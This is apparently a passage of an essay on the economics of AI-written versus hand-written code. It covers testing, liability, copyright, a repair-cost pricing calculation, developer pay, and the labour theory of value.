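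Whether a person or an AI wrote the code is also a crude guide to its quality. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026) warns that AI tools add to technical debt, the future work that shortcuts in code make necessary, and puts the cost of such debt in the US at $2.4 trillion or more. But its examples are human decisions from long before AI: 60-year-old banking systems that nobody properly documented, and years stored as two digits, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars to fix before 2000. A buyer would learn more by asking who tested the code, and how, than by asking who wrote it.

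This applies especially to security, because the buyer may not discover a weakness until an attacker does. A specialist who tries to break into the program protects the buyer better than a promise that no AI was involved.

**Someone who understands the code** is harder to replace with a test. If a payroll program fails the day before payday, the company needs a person who knows why it calculates overtime as it does. With hand-written code, that person is usually the author. With AI-written code, there may be no such person. In Anthropic's randomised trial, developers who had built something with an AI assistant did worse on a quiz about it than those who had worked without one. But authors change jobs, and a developer who has directed an agent carefully may understand the result well. The company can ask in the contract for a named person who can explain and repair the program.

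**Liability** depends mostly on who sells the software. A customer whose supplier delivers a faulty program has a claim under their contract, whether a developer or an agent made the mistake. A revised European Union directive, due to apply from December 2026, also counts software as a product, so people harmed by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker. A company that builds its own tool with an agent has no supplier to sue, and AI companies' terms generally limit what they will pay. The company loses a valuable protection, but it would also lose it if its own staff wrote the tool by hand.

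All this matters much less to the user of an app than to the company that has to maintain it. Someone who pays $30 for a budgeting app can see whether it adds up her spending, and can switch if it stops working. Its security matters to her because it holds her bank details, but she can't judge the code and would probably rely on reviews or the company's reputation. The company has to change the program every time a bank alters its data format, perhaps for ten years, and this can cost a great deal if nobody can follow the code, even if it works perfectly today.

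### Copyright in AI-written code

US copyright law gives hand-written code an advantage over even well-tested AI-written code because it protects only works with a human author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed this requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about an image whose owner had named a machine as its only author. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of an AI system's output.

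A person can still hold copyright in her own contribution, such as code she wrote or rewrote, or the way she selected and arranged the pieces. So copyright may protect only parts of a program that a developer built with an agent. If an agent wrote the whole program from a one-line request, the program's owner may have no copyright in the code.

For many companies this is a small loss. They keep their code on their own computers, where trade secret law and employees' contracts protect it, and customers never receive a copy. A company that wants a tool for its own staff doesn't need to stop others from copying it. The loss is greater for companies that sell copies of their programs and for owners who plan to sell their company, since a buyer will want to know what it would own.

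Copyright in hand-written code is also worth less than it was, because it has never stopped a rival from writing a new program that does the same job, and AI has made writing one much cheaper.

AI-written code carries a legal risk because a model may reproduce protected code it learned from. Some AI companies promise to cover business customers' legal costs if this happens. Buyers of human-written code face the risk too, because developers also copy code they shouldn't.

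### The most that a hand-written feature is worth

These differences can be expressed as a price. Suppose an AI-made feature costs $4,000, including a developer's time to direct and review the work, and the buyer expects to spend another $3,000 on repairs. A hand-written version costs $10,000 and she expects $1,000 of repairs. If the two are equally useful, she compares the total cost:

- AI-made: $4,000 + $3,000 = $7,000
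- hand-written: $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The most she should pay for the hand-written version is the price at which the totals are equal, which is $7,000 − $1,000 = $6,000. In general,

*highest price for hand-written code = price of AI-made code + its expected repairs − expected repairs to hand-written code*

In this case, hand-written code is worth $2,000 more than AI-made code because it saves that much in repairs. That makes it worth $6,000, so a buyer who pays $10,000 has overpaid by $4,000. Any value she gets from full copyright would add to the $6,000.

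The answer depends heavily on the repairs to AI-made code. With the other figures unchanged:

| Expected repairs to AI-made code | Highest price for hand-written code |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $4,000 |
| $3,000 | $6,000 |
| $7,000 | $10,000 |
| $12,000 | $15,000 |

The hand-written feature is worth its $10,000 price only if the buyer expects AI-made code to need $7,000 of repairs, seven times as much as hand-written code. Nobody has measured this ratio over the life of a program, and studies of maintainability have mixed results and give no dollar figures. A buyer of a small internal tool could reasonably assume a ratio near one, while a hospital buying software that sets drug doses might assume a very high cost of failure.

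Timing and risk also change the most a buyer should pay. If the repairs come after two years and she could earn 10% a year on her money in the meantime, the $2,000 difference is worth about $1,650 today, so she should pay at most $5,650. Risk can raise the limit. A 3% chance of losing $100,000 costs $3,000 on average, the same as a 30% chance of losing $10,000, but a small firm that could not survive losing $100,000 might sensibly pay well over $6,000 to cut the chance of that loss from 3% to 1%.

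### Whether developers cost too much

In this example, nearly all of the $4,000 for the AI-made feature pays for 40 hours of a developer's time at $100 an hour. The example shows that paying for 100 hours is too expensive if 40 hours and an agent will do, but it doesn't show that developers are overpaid for the 40 hours.

To test that, suppose the buyer lets the agent work alone. The tool costs $65, and nobody checks the result. The checked feature costs $7,000 in total, so the unchecked one is cheaper only if it needs less than $6,935 of repairs. The developer is therefore worth her fee only if she prevents at least $3,935 of repairs. If the unchecked feature would need $9,000 of repairs, she prevents $6,000 of them and is worth about $150 an hour. If it would need only $5,000, she prevents $2,000 and costs nearly twice that.

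Companies' behaviour suggests that they still value human review for most work, although this may be changing. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied put more labour into review after adopting agents, while the company with the doubling target let about a third of its pull requests through without human review. If that code continues to need few repairs, the company was right to stop paying people to read it.

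The case that developers are paid more than AI would cost for the same result is strongest for small, well-specified changes, which junior developers often make. The fall in junior hiring at companies that adopted Copilot fits this. But a junior's salary also pays for her training, which an agent does not replace. AI alone rarely delivers the same result as more experienced developers, since someone still has to decide what to build and take responsibility for it. Their pay may be too high for reasons other than cheaper code, such as a shortage of people with their skills.

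### Whether effort deserves payment

Some people may accept this arithmetic and still feel that a developer who spent 100 hours on a feature deserves more than one who spent 40. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, a developer describes the years it took to learn the craft and writes, "It feels like something valuable is being taken away, and suddenly."

That fairly describes what has happened to the skill's price, and it gives other people some reason to care about the loss, but it does not mean that a customer owes more for the code. If customers paid by the hour, a developer could raise the price by working more slowly and would have no reason to use a better tool. A customer can consistently think that the developer deserves help with retraining or generous severance, and that the feature is worth $4,000.

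The best argument for rewarding effort is that people control it in a way they don't control talent or luck. This makes effort a plausible basis for praise, and perhaps for deciding how a society should share its income. It is a much less plausible basis for setting individual prices, because buyers usually can't see how hard someone worked, and the person who worked hardest may have made something nobody wants.

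Customers often agree to pay by the hour because neither side knows at the start how long the work will take, and an hourly contract spares the developer from guessing. They aren't necessarily making the mistake of rewarding effort for its own sake, although a customer who pays for 100 hours should now ask whether 40 would have been enough.

There is little evidence that people pay for effort itself. Kruger's participants seem to have treated long hours as evidence of quality. If so, their mistake was about the work, not about what its maker deserves. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, 64% of those who said they would pay more for human writing gave writers' livelihoods as a reason, but the label did not change what they offered. Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers that their money would go to the game's designer and told others that it would not, and found no difference in what the two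 groups paid.

### The claim compared with the labour theory of value

The claim that human-written code is overvalued resembles an attack on the labour theory of value, because it implies that people price code by the work that went into it. But Marx also rejected pricing by one producer's actual effort, as his example of the hand-loom weavers shows. He would have agreed that a customer who pays for 100 hours of work on a feature that normally takes 40 pays too much.

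Both theories of value put the hand-written feature at $6,000 if repairs count as labour. The AI-made feature takes 40 hours to make and 30 to repair, so a working feature takes 70 hours. The hand-written one still needs 10 hours of repairs, so when the developer delivers it, it is worth 60 hours of labour, or $6,000 at $100 an hour, and her other 40 hours add nothing to its value.

The theories differ over what "overvalued" means. Calling something overvalued requires a standard independent of what people pay for it, and in the labour theory, that standard is the time a good normally takes to make. By that standard, a price can be too high even if every buyer pays it gladly and knows all the facts. Charging $30 for a copy of an app that took minutes of labour per customer would be an example, though Ricardo's rule excludes goods protected by copyright.

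On the marginal account, a good's value comes from what buyers want. A buyer who wants hand-written code for its own sake, and knows exactly what she is getting, therefore makes no mistake by paying $10,000 for it, just as someone who pays extra for a hand-knitted jumper makes no mistake. To show that she overvalues the code, a critic has to show either that she underestimates the repairs it will need, or has some other false belief about it, or that she would pay less after thinking it over.

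This is why the experiments with labels can't settle the matter alone. When people lower their estimate of a painting after learning that an AI made it, they may be using effort as a poor guide to quality, or they may care who painted it. Imas's forecast in *What will be scarce?* assumes that people care who makes what they buy. As AI makes other goods cheap, he expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. He attributes this to a desire for exclusive things that other people also want.

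Imas's argument is more convincing for a restaurant meal or a painting than for code. Owners can display a painting, and guests can see who made it, but hardly anyone sees a payroll program's code, and nobody gains status because a person wrote it. Some customers will pay for a developer who visits their office and listens to their problems, but they would presumably value her visits just as much if she used an agent to write the code. On the marginal account, then, the standard for most code is close to the $6,000 calculation, because buyers want software that works and keeps working.

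### Overvaluing AI work

The same calculation can also show a company undervaluing hand-written code. Suppose the company compares only purchase prices and won't pay more for a hand-written feature than the $4,000 that the AI-made version costs. It will turn down a developer who offers to write the feature by hand for $5,000. But including repairs, her version would have cost $6,000, while the AI-made version costs $7,000.

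This mistake is easy to make because the savings from AI-written code appear immediately, while the repairs come later, often out of another team's budget. People's impressions don't correct it. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and a manager who hears from such developers will overestimate what the tools are worth.

AI can also create extra work for people who never chose to use it. After Copilot arrived, the core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code, and their output of original code fell by 19%. A company that counts the extra code from everyone else but not the lost work of its best developers will overvalue the tool. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* reports a similar pattern in office work, where colleagues have to redo polished but poor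 AI output. It puts the cost at $9 million a year, which seems to be a survey-based estimate for a company with 10,000 employees. That would be about $900 per employee, which is enough to matter but small compared with most salaries.

People who build their own tools with an agent may be especially likely to overvalue them, as the furniture buyers overvalued what they had assembled. A manager who spends a weekend directing an agent to build an expense tracker may prefer it to a better one that costs $20 a month.

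A company can find out which mistake it is making by recording whether each feature was hand-written or AI-made, then comparing what it spends over the next two years on repairs to features of similar size in the same program. If AI-made features need $1,000 of repairs, the same as hand-written ones, the company should pay no extra for hand-written code. If they need $7,000, it was right to pay $10,000 for a hand-written feature.
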